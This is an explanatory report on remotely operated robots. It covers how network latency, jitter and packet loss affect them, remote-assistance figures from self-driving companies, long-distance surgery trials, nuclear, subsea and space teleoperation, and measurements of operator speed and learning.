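Video takes up nearly all the capacity of a remote-control link. The three cameras that Lv and colleagues tested needed 16 megabits per second at a modest resolution and 46 at a higher one. A single high-resolution stereo camera needed 80. Most of their command messages were smaller than a kilobyte, so sending a hundred per second takes less than 1 megabit per second. Upload speed therefore matters far more at the shop than at the operator's office.

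A sharper picture also takes longer to arrive. The most detailed camera took 280 ms to show a change in the headset, more than four times as long as the modest set-up. Spare capacity reduces the delay because each set of pictures takes less time to send. At 46 megabits per second and 30 pictures a second, sending each set takes about 31 ms on a 50-megabit connection and 15 ms on a 100-megabit one.

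Jitter, the variation in latency, forces a choice between smooth motion and quick response. In *Effects of Locomotion and Viewpoint Control on Immersive Robot Telepresence for Navigation* (2026), a command typically made the round trip in 9 ms, but one in twenty took 36 ms or longer. Software can smooth the motion by holding early data until the late data arrives, but here that would quadruple the typical delay to 36 ms.

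Data that is lost or arrives out of order can send a robot arm the wrong way. Zhang and colleagues describe an operator who sends five hand positions, but the third never arrives. The arm stops at the second and then jumps towards the fourth, cutting a corner that the operator had steered around. If the fifth position arrives early, the arm goes there first and then turns back. Losses became more frequent as the researchers moved from fast Wi-Fi to a 4G mobile network.

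A lost piece of video can spoil every later picture until the robot sends a complete one, because most compressed pictures record only the changes since an earlier picture. The headset can request the missing piece, but the round trip takes at least 30 ms between Manila and Tokyo and 110 ms between Manila and San Francisco.

Fibre is the steadiest way to connect a robot that stays in one place. A robot that moves needs a radio link, and 5G adds roughly 20 ms each way and raises the risk of lost data. Low-orbit satellites can reach a mine or farm that has no cable. They fly about 550 kilometres up, a distance light can cover in both directions in less than 4 ms. Light travels about one and a half times as fast in space as in glass, so a signal passed between satellites could in principle get from Manila to San Francisco in about 40 ms, compared with 55 ms by fibre. In practice, queues and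 indirect routes add delay. Each satellite also passes out of view within minutes, and switching to the next one can cause jitter or a short gap in the connection.

When a link fails completely, a shelf-stacking arm can stop and hold its position, but a moving car cannot just stop in traffic. Several self-driving companies told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles typically pull over if they cannot reach an operator in time.

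### What the self-driving companies reported

The companies that answered the senator in 2026 gave these one-way latencies between vehicle and remote assistant.

| Company | One-way latency (ms) |
|---|---|
| Waymo, staff in the United States | 150 |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 |
| Nuro | 200 |
| May Mobility | 100–140, at worst 500 |
| Motional | 300 from the vehicle, 80 to it |
| Zoox | at worst 333 |
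| Aurora, Tesla | not given |

Motional's two figures differ probably because video is slow to process and send, while a short instruction is not.

Waymo argued that network infrastructure matters more than distance, and Markey's office replied that the company's own figures undermine this. Both are partly right. For a car in San Francisco, a signal over fibre takes 38 to 50 ms longer from the Philippines than from Waymo's sites in Michigan and Arizona. Distance therefore causes up to half of the extra 100 ms of delay, and the network or the equipment must cause the rest. Even with American staff, distance causes less than half of the 150 ms delay.

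The senator's report says that a latency of only 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous, citing a 2019 study by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues, *Teleoperation: the holy grail to solve problems of automated driving?* An earlier letter from Markey's office said only that such a delay can reduce driving performance. Neither document says whether the 300 ms is one-way or round-trip. The difference matters for Waymo, whose overseas link is below 300 ms one way but would be at about 500 ms round trip if both directions are equally slow.

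A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 4 metres in 300 ms. At Tesla's remote-driving limit of 10 miles per hour, it travels 1.3 metres, so the low limit partly offsets the delay. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* reports a delay of 150 to 160 ms from camera to screen on test equipment. That leaves some margin below 300 ms, but the figure excludes the 5G link, the time to send the operator's command back, and the car's response time.

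The 300 ms figure applies to driving, and Markey's office acknowledges that no research has established what latency is dangerous for remote assistance. There is no federal limit either, although his office has announced a bill that would set one. A quarter-second delay does not matter when an adviser is confirming that a lorry is parked. Delay is riskier when the answer depends on something that is about to change, such as the stop sign on a school bus. It is not known whether latency contributed to the Waymo school-bus incident, a question raised in the senator's report.

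### Ways to work with the delay

A predictive display draws a simulated robot over the delayed video. The operator works with the simulation, which responds at once, and the real arm follows after the delay. Sheridan (1984) reported that this reliably shortened a variety of tasks at delays of 1 to 3 seconds. He put the saving at 50 to 150 percent, but the time a task takes cannot fall by more than 100 percent, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

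Zhang and colleagues have designed a system in which both the headset and the robot make predictions. The headset estimates where the arm is now from the operator's latest hand movement, and the robot fills in missing hand positions by planning a path from where it is to the next position it has received. They have not published how much time this saves. Prediction works for the arm because the arm follows commands, but it works much less well for a bottle that slips or rolls, which is what an operator has to deal with in a shop rescue.

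Shared control lets the operator be less precise. If software can close the gripper correctly from anywhere within 10 centimetres of the bottle, the operator's target grows from 2 centimetres to 10. By MacKenzie and Ware's law, the movement at the San Francisco latency then takes 1.1 seconds instead of 2.0. Niemeyer and colleagues describe other ways to divide the work. The robot can keep hold of an object by itself, or software can keep the operator's hand within a safe region, as a ruler guides a pencil.

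The robot can also manage contact forces itself, without sending them over the link. In the Maniformer tests, an arm that yielded to pressure opened a door in all 30 attempts, while a stiff arm succeeded in 83% of attempts. Yielding also cut the peak force from about 120 newtons to 35. The tests did not use a long link, but the robot responds to contact locally, so latency should affect that response much less.

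Remote control can tolerate the longest delays when the operator sends goals, because the operator waits once per goal rather than once per movement. In *Location-Independent Robot-Assisted Finishing*, the operator recorded the arm's positions one at a time and checked them on a virtual copy before the real arm moved. This worked despite a round-trip delay of 563 ms, which was too slow for continuous control, but it could not handle the quick corrections a person makes when guiding a tool against a surface.

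Supervisory control depends on a robot that can already do most of the job. The tasks that are easiest to supervise from overseas are therefore often the ones closest to full automation, while delicate handling of unfamiliar objects remains hard to do remotely.

### Which tasks tolerate which delay

The effect of delay depends on a task's pace as well as the precision it needs. In *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots* (2026), operators steered a surgical guidewire successfully in 53 of 54 attempts, with one-way delays of up to 392 ms for commands and 522 ms for video. A robot fault caused the one failure. *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency* found that people tracing a path stayed accurate at delays beyond 1.5 seconds by moving and pausing, but lost much of that accuracy when the experimenters set the pace. The figures below come from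 different machines and measures, so they are a rough guide.

| Task | Delay and result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling contact through a force-feedback handle | About 20 ms gave a realistic feel in a space robot | Niemeyer and colleagues |
| Reaching a 2 cm target by direct control | Best below about 100 ms round-trip; an extra 200 ms doubles the time | *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* |
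| Steering a mobile robot | Speed and accuracy fall between 200 and 300 ms | *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* |
| Remote driving | Possibly dangerous at 300 ms | Neumeier and colleagues, cited by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey |
| Advising a self-driving car | Companies report 80 to 300 ms one-way on average; no known safe limit | Office of Senator Edward J. Markey |
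| Setting positions that the robot then carries out | Worked at 563 ms round-trip | *Location-Independent Robot-Assisted Finishing Using Digital Twins and Extended Reality* |
| Moving a bottle without time pressure | 75% succeeded at about 1 second | Capy and colleagues |
| Tracing a path | People begin to move and pause beyond 1.5 seconds | *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency* |
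| Stacking blocks by move-and-wait | Possible but slow at 3.5 seconds round-trip | Black |

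## Remote surgery, nuclear hot cells, subsea vehicles and space robots

Surgeons have used robots to remove tumours from patients on other continents, and an astronaut in orbit has used a robot on the ground to fit a metal peg into a tight hole. Both tasks are much finer work than picking up a can, so distance alone does not rule out skilled handling. But the operators were experts, the sites were prepared, and someone near the machine could usually take over.

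### The first transatlantic operation

In September 2001, surgeons in New York removed the gallbladder of a 68-year-old woman in Strasbourg, about 6,200 kilometres away. *Transcontinental Robot-Assisted Remote Telesurgery* (Marescaux, Leroy and colleagues, 2002) describes the operation, which used direct control. The surgeon moved handles at a console, and two robot arms repeated the movements with instruments inside the patient. A third arm held the camera. The operation took 54 minutes, including about ten spent changing instruments, and the patient went home after 48 hours without complications.

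Round-trip latency was 155 ms throughout, and the network caused only about half of it. France Telecom reserved 10 megabits per second on a fibre connection, gave the robot's commands priority over other data and kept an identical line as a backup. Few hospitals had a connection like this, so the surgeons worked from a telecom office in Manhattan.

Much of the operation happened at the bedside. A team in Strasbourg inflated the abdomen, inserted the tubes for the instruments, set up the robot's arms, exposed the tissue and applied the clips. The surgeons in New York cut the gallbladder free, and a surgeon in Strasbourg removed it. The robot cost about $1 million, and a year's use of the line cost between $100,000 and $200,000. Marescaux and colleagues admitted that remote surgery might not be cost-effective if it only extended what surgeons already did.

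Few hospitals followed over the next two decades, but surgeons in Hamilton, Ontario, ran a service for patients in North Bay, about 400 kilometres away. *From the operating room to the cloud* (Yadav, Balkhy and Gundeti, 2026) reports that they had no serious complications in their first 21 operations and never switched to open surgery. *Remote Robotic Technology in Minimally Invasive Spinal Surgery* puts the round-trip latency at 135 to 140 ms, almost as long as across the Atlantic. Light takes only 4 ms to travel through 400 kilometres of fibre and back, so the equipment and the network must have caused nearly all of the delay.

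### Trials in China

The best evidence on reliability is a randomised trial, *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). It assigned 72 patients who needed a cancerous prostate or a kidney tumour removed to robotic surgery, with the surgeon either in another city or in the same hospital. The cities were 1,000 to 2,800 kilometres apart, and the network's round-trip latency averaged 20 to 47.5 ms, excluding delays from the camera and display.

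All 32 remote operations succeeded. Success meant following the planned steps without serious injury to a blood vessel or organ, and without switching to the console in the patient's operating room. Of the 31 local operations, 30 succeeded. The other started three days late because equipment had crushed a cable on the robot. Nine patients withdrew before surgery, mainly because they distrusted the Chinese-made robot or remote surgery.

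After adjusting for the withdrawals and for differences between surgeons, Wang and colleagues estimated that the success rate was 2 percentage points higher with remote surgery than with local surgery. The plausible range ran from 3 points lower to 15 points higher, so even the low end was well within the 10-point reduction they had set in advance as acceptable. The median operation took 152 minutes remotely and 135 locally, but the trial was too small to show whether distance caused the difference.

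It was also too small to rule out rare failures, because a run of 32 successes is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9%. The surgical teams judged success themselves, against criteria set beforehand, and they knew which operations were remote.

The remote group also had a lot of support. Every surgeon had completed more than 500 robotic operations. Engineers checked the dedicated lines before each procedure, and a local surgeon could take over from a second console in the patient's operating room. The trial therefore shows that remote surgery can be about as reliable as local surgery when a hospital pays for both a remote expert and a local surgeon.

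*Safety and reliability of telesurgery in China* (Tai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported an earlier trial that had no local group for comparison. Surgeons completed all 18 operations remotely, between cities 450 to 2,200 kilometres apart, with average round-trip network latencies of 17 to 53 ms. Four patients had minor complications such as fever, pain or infection. Both trials had at least one author from Shenzhen Edge Medical, the company that makes the robot.

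### Operations between continents

Fewer patients have had surgery across a border, and most reports cover only one or a few. *The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care* (Aldousari, Almarzouq and colleagues, 2025) is one of the more detailed accounts. Between December 2024 and April 2025, a surgeon in Shanghai removed three prostates and two kidney tumours from patients in Kuwait City. None had complications, and all went home within three days.

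Round-trip latency averaged 167 ms. The signals travelled about 28,000 kilometres there and back, twice the straight-line distance. Light in fibre takes 140 ms to cover that route, so distance and routing caused most of the delay, unlike on the Ontario link.

In August 2026, two Philippine surgeons in Shanghai operated on a 53-year-old patient in Quezon City, Metro Manila. Xinhua's *Filipino surgeons perform Philippine 1st telesurgery in China's Shanghai* (2026) describes it as the Philippines' first remote operation, with a local team on standby. 华侨网's *菲律宾完成首例远程手术 两名医生在上海远程操控机器人* (2026) reports that it was a prostate operation and went smoothly. Neither report gives the latency, but the cities are about 1,850 kilometres apart, so light in fibre would need at least 18 or 19 ms for the round trip.

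Surgeons then operated over longer distances. In November, surgeons at a conference in Wuhan operated on a patient in Athens (李, 2026, *医生在武汉、患者在雅典，跨洲际隔空手术取得成功*). A Spanish surgeon in Shanghai removed a chest tumour from a patient in Madrid (Europa Press, 2026, *Diego González Rivas realiza desde Shanghái una telecirugía transcontinental pionera*). The patient left hospital within 24 hours. Earlier in the year, a surgeon in London had operated on a prostate cancer patient from Gibraltar. *How China is edging toward a robotic surgery hub* (廖, 2026) calls that operation a milestone but not proof of routine adoption.

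| Year | Surgeon's location – patient's location | Distance (km) | Round-trip latency (ms) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | New York – Strasbourg | 6,200 | 155 | Marescaux and colleagues |
| 2024–25 | Shanghai – Kuwait City | 6,935 | 160–181 (average for each operation) | Aldousari and colleagues |
| 2025 | Florida – Angola | 11,000 | 146 | Yadav and colleagues |
| 2026 | London – Gibraltar | 2,400 | Not given | 廖 |
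| 2026 | Georgetown, Guyana – Indore, India | 20,000 (probably the cable route) | 290–300 | Yadav and colleagues |
| 2026 | Shanghai – Quezon City | 1,850 | Not given | Xinhua |
| 2026 | Wuhan – Athens | Over 8,000 | Not given | 李 |
| 2026 | Shanghai – Madrid | Over 10,000 | Not given | Europa Press |

The operation between Guyana and India is the longest on record. The two cities are about 14,000 kilometres apart in a straight line, so the 20,000 kilometres that Yadav and colleagues report is probably the length of the connection. A heart surgeon spent almost five hours freeing an artery from the patient's chest wall, and nothing went wrong. The latency was at the 300 ms that Marescaux and colleagues had estimated as the safe maximum, though there is still no agreed limit.

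Hospitals and robot makers have little reason to announce their failures, so this record probably looks better than the full one. Some of the operations served more to demonstrate the connection than to bring in a distant expert. The surgeon in Shanghai worked from the robot maker's headquarters and was the Kuwaiti patients' own urologist, which presumably avoided most questions about licensing a foreign doctor. In Wuhan, visiting doctors operated on patients back in their home countries with help from Chinese technicians.

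Remote surgery may be closer to routine inside China. Zhang Xu, a urologist whose team helped develop the technology and ran the randomised trial, told 李 that several Chinese hospitals now regularly work together on remote operations. The United States is further behind. ABC News' *Doctor performs surgery on patient at hospital 35 miles away using robotics* (2026) reports that the first remote operation between two American hospitals was in October 2026, as part of a study authorised by the Food and Drug Administration. A qualified surgeon was in the room with the patient. The study had already included nearly a dozen operations between Orlando and Luanda, Angola.

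### What the bedside team is for

In Kuwait, an experienced robotic surgeon stayed in the operating room with written rules for taking control. He was to take over if, for example, latency stayed above 300 ms for more than five minutes, the video failed or the patient became unstable. Switching consoles took less than five seconds. If the robot broke down, he could use another or operate without one. Latency passed 300 ms for a second or two at a time during the first operation, but he never had to step in.

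*Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system* (Artifon, Kfouri and colleagues, 2026) describes five operations between hospitals 5 kilometres apart, over an ordinary wired network with a latency of about 12 ms. Near the end of the first, a cable came loose on the patient's side and the remote surgeon, in São Paulo, lost control of the robot. The bedside surgeon finished the last ten minutes or so, and the patient went home the next day. During another operation the power failed briefly, but the hospital's back-up supply kept the robot running.

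The connection between the São Paulo hospitals worked throughout. The one failure in the trial by Wang and colleagues was also a damaged cable beside the patient, and the surgeon in that case was not operating remotely. A better long-distance connection would not have prevented either problem.

*Pioneering telesurgery in gynecology* describes a successful hysterectomy over a standard network between two Belgian hospitals 20 kilometres apart. The remote surgeon felt slightly less in control than usual, but having a colleague on standby at the bedside helped make up for this. Remote surgeons using commercial robots get no true force feedback, so they have to judge by eye how hard they are pulling on tissue.

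Radio links are another reason for caution. *Early clinical experience with the Toumai robotic system in general surgery* lists a stomach operation over 5G with a total delay of 226 ms at 15 kilometres, and a gallbladder operation with an average latency of 43 ms at 70 kilometres, though the two figures may not measure the same thing. At 5,000 kilometres, Yadav and colleagues report 73 ms over a dedicated line but 159 ms over 5G combined with local networks.

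Satellite internet can be worse, with delays too long for a surgeon cutting near an artery. *A New Technological Approach to Robotic Telesurgery with Starlink* describes an experiment with a surgical robot in which communication lagged by a few seconds every five minutes, possibly because the connection was switching satellites.

The robots themselves may become much cheaper. Shi (2026), in *US scientists use Chinese humanoid robot to carry out keyhole surgery*, reports that surgeons operated on a pig by remotely controlling a Unitree humanoid. The basic version of Unitree's G1 humanoid sold for about $16,000 at launch, while the robot in Strasbourg cost $1 million. One animal operation is little evidence of safety in people, but it suggests that general-purpose hardware can make fairly precise movements when an expert controls it.

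### Hot cells and damaged reactors

A hot cell is a shielded room for radioactive material. Operators look in through a thick lead-glass window and use mechanical manipulators much like the early ones at Argonne. The manipulators have almost no delay, and the operator can feel what the gripper touches.

Even so, the work is slow. As a rule of thumb, a task in a hot cell takes several times as long as it would by hand, and it may take tens of times as long with a switch-controlled arm that gives the operator no force feedback. Much of this slowdown comes from the simple gripper and the limited view, so a faster connection would not remove it. The same is probably true of robots in shops, since the Maniformer team's simulated reaches were slow even without added latency.

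The Joint European Torus (JET) was a fusion experiment in England that ran until 2023. Its vessel was radioactive, so engineers worked inside it remotely with Mascot, a pair of force-feedback arms on the end of a long jointed boom. In 1998 they replaced parts of the vessel's inner lining entirely by remote control, and they later used Mascot to help install a new wall of several thousand tiles. The operators rehearsed in a full-size replica of the vessel, and designers shaped many of the parts and tools so that Mascot could handle them.

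At the Fukushima Daiichi power station in Japan, nobody could prepare the site in that way. Three reactors melted down there in 2011 and left an estimated 880 tonnes of debris. In August 2024 the owner, TEPCO, planned to retrieve its first sample using a telescopic device with a gripper at the tip, but called off the attempt before it began because workers had arranged the device's push pipes in the wrong order. In September the cameras at the tip stopped sending pictures. TEPCO retrieved the sample in November, and it weighed about 0.7 grams. A second sample, in April 2025, weighed about 0.2 grams.

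The JET and Fukushima projects both had specialist operators and large budgets, but their results were very different. JET's engineers had drawings of nearly everything Mascot would touch, while the Fukushima team was reaching into wreckage that people had seen only through cameras. Much of the Fukushima team's trouble came from setting up and maintaining the equipment.

### Piloting subsea vehicles from shore

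A remotely operated vehicle, or ROV, is an underwater robot that inspects pipelines, turns valves and carries tools. A cable connects it to a ship or platform, where its pilots have traditionally worked. An ROV that runs around the clock commonly needs about six people offshore, in two shifts of three.

Some companies have moved the pilots ashore. IKM Subsea, for example, has piloted an ROV at the Snorre B oil platform from a control room in Bryne, in south-western Norway. The ROV can stay on the seabed for months, so nobody has to launch and recover it for each job.

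Ocean Infinity, a marine survey company, has gone further with 78-metre ships designed for remote work. They sail with about 16 people, while the company says a conventional ship doing the same work would carry 40 to 50. These figures cover the whole crew, not only the ROV pilots, and they overstate the labour saved because some of the jobs have moved to land.

Subsea work is well suited to control from shore. An ROV can hold its depth and heading by itself, so a half-second delay over a satellite link is inconvenient but not usually dangerous. Many underwater valves have standard fittings made for ROVs. Ships are also expensive to run, and each person who stays ashore saves a cabin, meals and transport. Some people still have to work offshore to maintain the vehicles, and usually to launch them.

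### Robots commanded to and from orbit

In space, the route a signal takes can matter more than the distance between operator and robot. In Kontur-2, an experiment by the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and Russian partners in 2015 and 2016, cosmonauts on the International Space Station used a force-feedback joystick to move a robot in Germany. The station orbits only about 400 kilometres up and had a direct radio link to the ground, so round-trip latency was about 20 to 30 ms. The link lasted only about ten minutes, while the station passed overhead.

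Longer sessions go through relay satellites about 36,000 kilometres up, which raises the round-trip latency to around 0.8 seconds. In September 2015, the European Space Agency (ESA) astronaut Andreas Mogensen used such a link to control a rover in the Netherlands from the station. He drove the rover up to a board and had it push a metal peg into a hole about a sixth of a millimetre wider than the peg. His joystick let him feel the contact. The first attempt took 45 minutes and the second about 10.

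DLR and ESA have also tested supervisory control. From 2017, astronauts on the station used a tablet to give instructions to Justin, a DLR humanoid in a laboratory near Munich. For instance, an astronaut could tell Justin to wipe a solar panel, and the robot planned and made the movements itself. This required much less of the communications link, but Justin could do only jobs its engineers had prepared.

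Control in the other direction, from the ground to orbit, is older and in regular use. In DLR's ROTEX experiment in 1993, computers on the ground guided a robot arm on the space shuttle to catch a floating object, predicting the object's path to compensate for a delay of 5 to 7 seconds. Today, controllers in Houston and near Montreal carry out many of the routine movements of Canadarm2, the station's 17-metre arm. They plan the movements in advance, send commands in steps and check the result after each one.

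This is slow, but it frees astronauts for other work. In 2021, NASA's price for private customers was $130,000 for an hour of crew time, so a team on the ground can easily cost less than one astronaut.

In February 2024, surgeons in Lincoln, Nebraska, used the same connection to operate a small surgical robot on the station under direct control, with a delay of more than half a second. They made controlled cuts in rubber bands that stood in for tissue, but the test did not reproduce bleeding or the movement caused by a patient's breathing.

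### The support behind the successes

The table compares the conditions in these four fields with those of the shop robots operated from Manila.

| Field | Operators | Site | People on hand | Why remote work pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | Experienced robotic surgeons | Operating room, often with a second console and a back-up line | Another surgeon and a full team | A specialist can treat distant patients |
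| Nuclear | Specialists who rehearse | At JET, tools and parts adapted to the robot | Technicians outside the shielding | Radiation keeps people out |
| Subsea | Trained pilots | Valves with standard fittings | Usually a ship or platform crew | Places offshore are expensive |
| Space | Astronauts and flight controllers | Equipment made for the robot | Astronauts, or engineers beside a robot on the ground | Crew time is extremely expensive |
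| Shop robots | Office staff on call-centre pay | Shelves and familiar products | Shop staff | Shelf-stacking labour is scarce and costs more in Japan |

A cheap mass market mainly lacks tasks valuable enough to justify the cost of the other conditions. The dedicated line used in 2001 cost about as much per year as 30 to 60 operators in Manila earn. Connections are cheaper now, and the operations in São Paulo and Belgium used ordinary networks over short distances, but standby experts have not become cheaper in the same way. The patient in Florida had one surgeon at the console and another in the room, so the remote operation took more skilled labour than a local one would have.

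Shop work needs much less support because its failures matter less. If the connection fails, the robot can wait, and a shop assistant can pick up anything it drops. The robot's software can also recognise the products and shelves. Simple remote jobs in orderly places can therefore be done cheaply, without most of a hospital's precautions.

Hiring remote operators is not enough to get difficult work done in unprepared places. If a customer hired inexpensive operators to repair a generator at a site with no staff, they might be able to turn every bolt, but nobody would be there to reconnect a loose cable on the robot, the kind of fault that interrupted an operation in São Paulo.

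## How well remote operators perform and how they learn

People who work through a robot are usually much slower than when they use their own hands, even if the robot is nearby and the link adds almost no delay. Relative speed expresses the difference:

relative speed = time on site ÷ time through the robot

If a job takes 10 seconds by hand and 50 seconds through a robot, the relative speed is 0.2. Researchers usually time only the successful attempts, so the measure makes an interface look better than it is if people often fail with it.

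### Measured speeds

The most detailed comparison for household chores is in *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026). People did ten tasks with their own hands and through a pair of robot arms, 40 times with each method. They controlled the arms with three existing interfaces: GELLO, a small copy of the robot's arm that the operator moves and the robot imitates; FACTR, which is similar but adds force feedback; and a virtual reality (VR) interface. Three people with more than three months' experience of operating robots did the hand and VR trials.

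| Task | By hand (s) | FACTR (s) | GELLO (s) | VR (s) | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a towel | 22 | 198 | 179 | 234 | 0.09–0.12 |
| Take out and uncap a pen | 7 | 36 | 42 | 52 | 0.13–0.19 |
| Pour water | 12 | 87 | 93 | 104 | 0.12–0.14 |
| Open a box and measure it | 23 | 163 | 176 | 252 | 0.09–0.14 |
| Hand over a cup | 8 | 77 | 89 | 98 | 0.08–0.10 |
| Take the lids off three bowls | 14 | 89 | 108 | 186 | 0.08–0.16 |
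| Pick up a spoon | 19 | 192 | 231 | 328 | 0.06–0.10 |
| Scoop salt | 9 | 46 | 58 | 67 | 0.13–0.20 |
| Scoop rice | 11 | 48 | 52 | 74 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Scoop soybeans | 12 | 54 | 62 | 70 | 0.17–0.22 |

Doing every task once takes a total of 137 seconds by hand, 990 with FACTR, 1,090 with GELLO and 1,465 with VR, so the three interfaces are 14%, 13% and 9% as fast as working by hand. People succeeded in 99% of attempts by hand, 90% with FACTR, 82% with GELLO and 77% with VR. If a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one, a VR operator completes about 7% as many tasks per hour as someone working by hand. Some of the hand times look long, such as 19 seconds to pick up a spoon, so the real gap may be wider.

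Comparable measurements for warehouse picking and factory assembly are scarce. The pen task is probably the closest of these to picking, and the box task is closer to assembly.

The gap is smaller when the worker on site also has to use a tool or machine. In *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion*, Hoxha, Imamovic and colleagues (2026) asked 16 people, nine of them eye surgeons or trainees, to touch five targets inside a simulated eye, either holding the instrument themselves or steering a robot that held it. By the fourth attempt, the median time was 37.2 seconds by hand and 111 seconds through the robot, a relative speed of 0.34. Excavator operators already use levers in the cab, so they should lose even less by working remotely. In Japan, where remotely operated excavators clear landslides and volcanic debris, the rule of thumb is that the work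 takes up to about twice as long as with someone in the cab.

### Where the time goes

Lack of touch handicaps remote operators, but restoring it saves only a modest amount of time. Operators took 9% less time with FACTR, which has force feedback, than with GELLO, which doesn't, and they were slower at folding the towel. The success rate improved more, from 82% to 90%. Zhou and colleagues explain that operators without force feedback often hit something hard enough to trigger an emergency stop. The two devices also differ in other ways, so touch may not account for the whole difference.

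A surgical study and a nuclear study also suggest that force feedback helps remote operators but does not make them as good as people working by hand. In *Surgeon-Centered Analysis of Robot-Assisted Needle Driving Under Different Force Feedback Conditions*, people inserted a needle more slowly through a robot than by hand in two of three feedback conditions. *Assessing tele-manipulation systems using task performance for glovebox operations*, which covers work in sealed boxes for hazardous material, cites a virtual pick-and-place test in which force feedback made remote work more accurate, but people were still faster and more accurate by hand.

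People operate a robot more slowly through cameras than when they can see it directly. In *PUPPET* (Vats, Groshev and colleagues, 2026), 30 people drove a one-armed robot to a table, picked up a plastic cylinder and put it on a shelf. With the same keyboard and joystick, people averaged 72.1 seconds when they could see the robot directly and 95.0 seconds when they watched three camera feeds on a monitor. These averages exclude each person's first attempt.

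The cameras also made operators more dependent on other people. Operators completed 93% of attempts without a technician intervening when they had a direct view, but only 67% when they worked by camera. Every attempt succeeded, so the success rate alone does not show this difference.

Poor depth perception probably explains part of the loss. When the participants in the same experiment wore a VR headset that showed a three-dimensional copy of the laboratory, they averaged 68.7 seconds and worked without help in 90% of attempts. But in VR they also steered the robot's arm with their own arm instead of a keyboard, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of depth perception. The virtual copy depended on motion-capture cameras and markers on the objects, which a shop full of bottles would not have.

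Slow robot joints matter too. The eye-surgery robot could turn the instrument at no more than 1.5 degrees per second, while people working by hand reached 14.4. Hoxha and colleagues argue that this limit explains why the robot took three times as long, because the instrument moved at a quarter of the average manual speed over a path about a fifth shorter. But pauses would also lower the average speed, so it doesn't show that the joint limit was the cause. The robot's two turning joints were at their limit for only 6% and 12% of the time, and for 40% of the time the operators were neither aiming nor inserting the instrument, so they must have lost much of the time to hesitation, planning or repositioning their hands.

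The design of the controls accounts for some of those pauses. Operators had to hold down a button to aim and release it to push the instrument in, so they could not do both at once. They pressed and released it about 29 times per attempt, although five targets should have needed only five to ten switches.

Operators also lose time when the robot's arm bends differently from their own. GELLO has the same joints as the robot, so the operator can feel when the arm is running out of reach. With VR, software has to work out which joint movements will bring the robot's hand to where the operator's hand is. The ten tasks took 34% longer with VR than with GELLO, though the headset may have added to the difference by changing the operator's view.

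Grasping seems to be especially slow through a robot. In *Robotic versus Human Teleoperation for Remote Ultrasound* (2025), 15 volunteers scanned blood vessels directly, through a robot, and by guiding another person who held the probe. The two remote methods differed in total time by 1.8%, so the robot was about as quick as a guided human hand at sliding a probe over skin, which requires no grasping. In *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026), moving a rock took 47.7 seconds with a joystick and 18.4 seconds when the operator chose actions partly by gaze and software carried them out. Nearly three-quarters of the saving came from grasping, which took 27.8 seconds with the joystick and 6.6 seconds with the software.

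Software can also help while the operator keeps direct control. Zhou and colleagues trained a program on 500 recorded attempts, good and bad, to estimate whether the operator's current movement was likely to end in failure. When the risk rises, motors in the control arm resist the movement and nudge the operator towards a safer one. The success rate rose to 98.5%, almost the same as by hand. The ten tasks took 844 seconds, which was 15% less than with FACTR but still about six times as long as by hand.

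There is less evidence about fatigue, because most experiments last only a few attempts. Operators of the eye-surgery robot moved their fingers about twice as much as when they held the instrument directly, so controlling it may be tiring over a full day. But the finger measurements came from the last attempt of each session, when people were already tired, and the measuring gloves slowed them down. *Dataset and Analysis of Long-Term Skill Acquisition in Robot-Assisted Minimally Invasive Surgery* (2025) followed 18 surgical trainees who practised before, during and after 26-hour hospital shifts over six months. They improved steadily, with only hints that fatigue affected them.

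### Control devices and a short training course

Operators do not need expensive equipment. *COBALT* (Agarwal, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested a platform, developed mainly at Georgia Tech, that lets people control simulated or real robots over the internet. Twelve participants each used two of four devices, assigned at random, for four simulated tasks: lifting an object, assembling three pieces, putting away a mug and making coffee. They had to succeed five times at each task with each device, and could reset the scene and start again when an attempt went wrong.

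The last column gives the estimated total time per success, assuming that an attempt ending in a reset takes as long as a successful one.

| Device | Average time per success (s) | Attempts ending in a reset | Time per success with resets (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VR headset | 25.6 | 42% | 44 |
| Smartphone | 30.0 | 29% | 42 |
| 3D mouse (a knob the user pushes and twists) | 31.1 | 34% | 47 |
| Keyboard | 46.5 | 38% | 75 |

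VR was the fastest device, but participants had to reset most often with it. When resets are included, the phone did about as well. Only about six people used each device, and times varied widely, so the order of the three fastest devices could be due to chance. The keyboard was clearly slower, probably because it moves the robot in small fixed steps, one direction at a time.

The phone's result matters for recruitment because most potential operators already own a phone. Agarwal and colleagues later used phones to collect demonstrations from people in nine countries.

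Half of the participants took a training course before the main tasks. They first moved a gripper to targets, then turned a beam to match a circle, then combined the two movements. Next, they practised these skills under time pressure and traced increasingly thin lines.

The trained group finished the tasks faster and reset less often with all four devices. Both differences were statistically significant, but Agarwal and colleagues show the sizes only in charts. They also seem to have counted every recorded attempt as independent evidence, although the attempts came from only 12 people. The course probably helped, but the evidence is weaker than the reported odds of less than one in 10,000 suggest.

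### Learning curves

Operators usually improve quickly at first and then more slowly. The power law of practice describes this pattern:

Tₙ = T₁ × n^(−b)

Tₙ is the time the nth attempt takes, T₁ is the time the first takes, and b measures how fast the person learns. Doubling the number of attempts multiplies the time by 2^(−b).

In the experiment by Vats and colleagues, the average time with camera feeds fell from 181.2 seconds on the first attempt to 104.2 on the second and 85.7 on the third. The first two times give b:

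b = log(181.2 ÷ 104.2) ÷ log 2 = 0.80

The law then predicts 181.2 × 3^(−0.80), or about 75 seconds, for the third attempt. People took 11 seconds longer, so their learning slowed more than the law predicts. The error is larger with VR, where the three attempts took 147.7, 71.7 and 65.6 seconds. The same calculation gives a b of 1.04 and predicts 47 seconds for the third.

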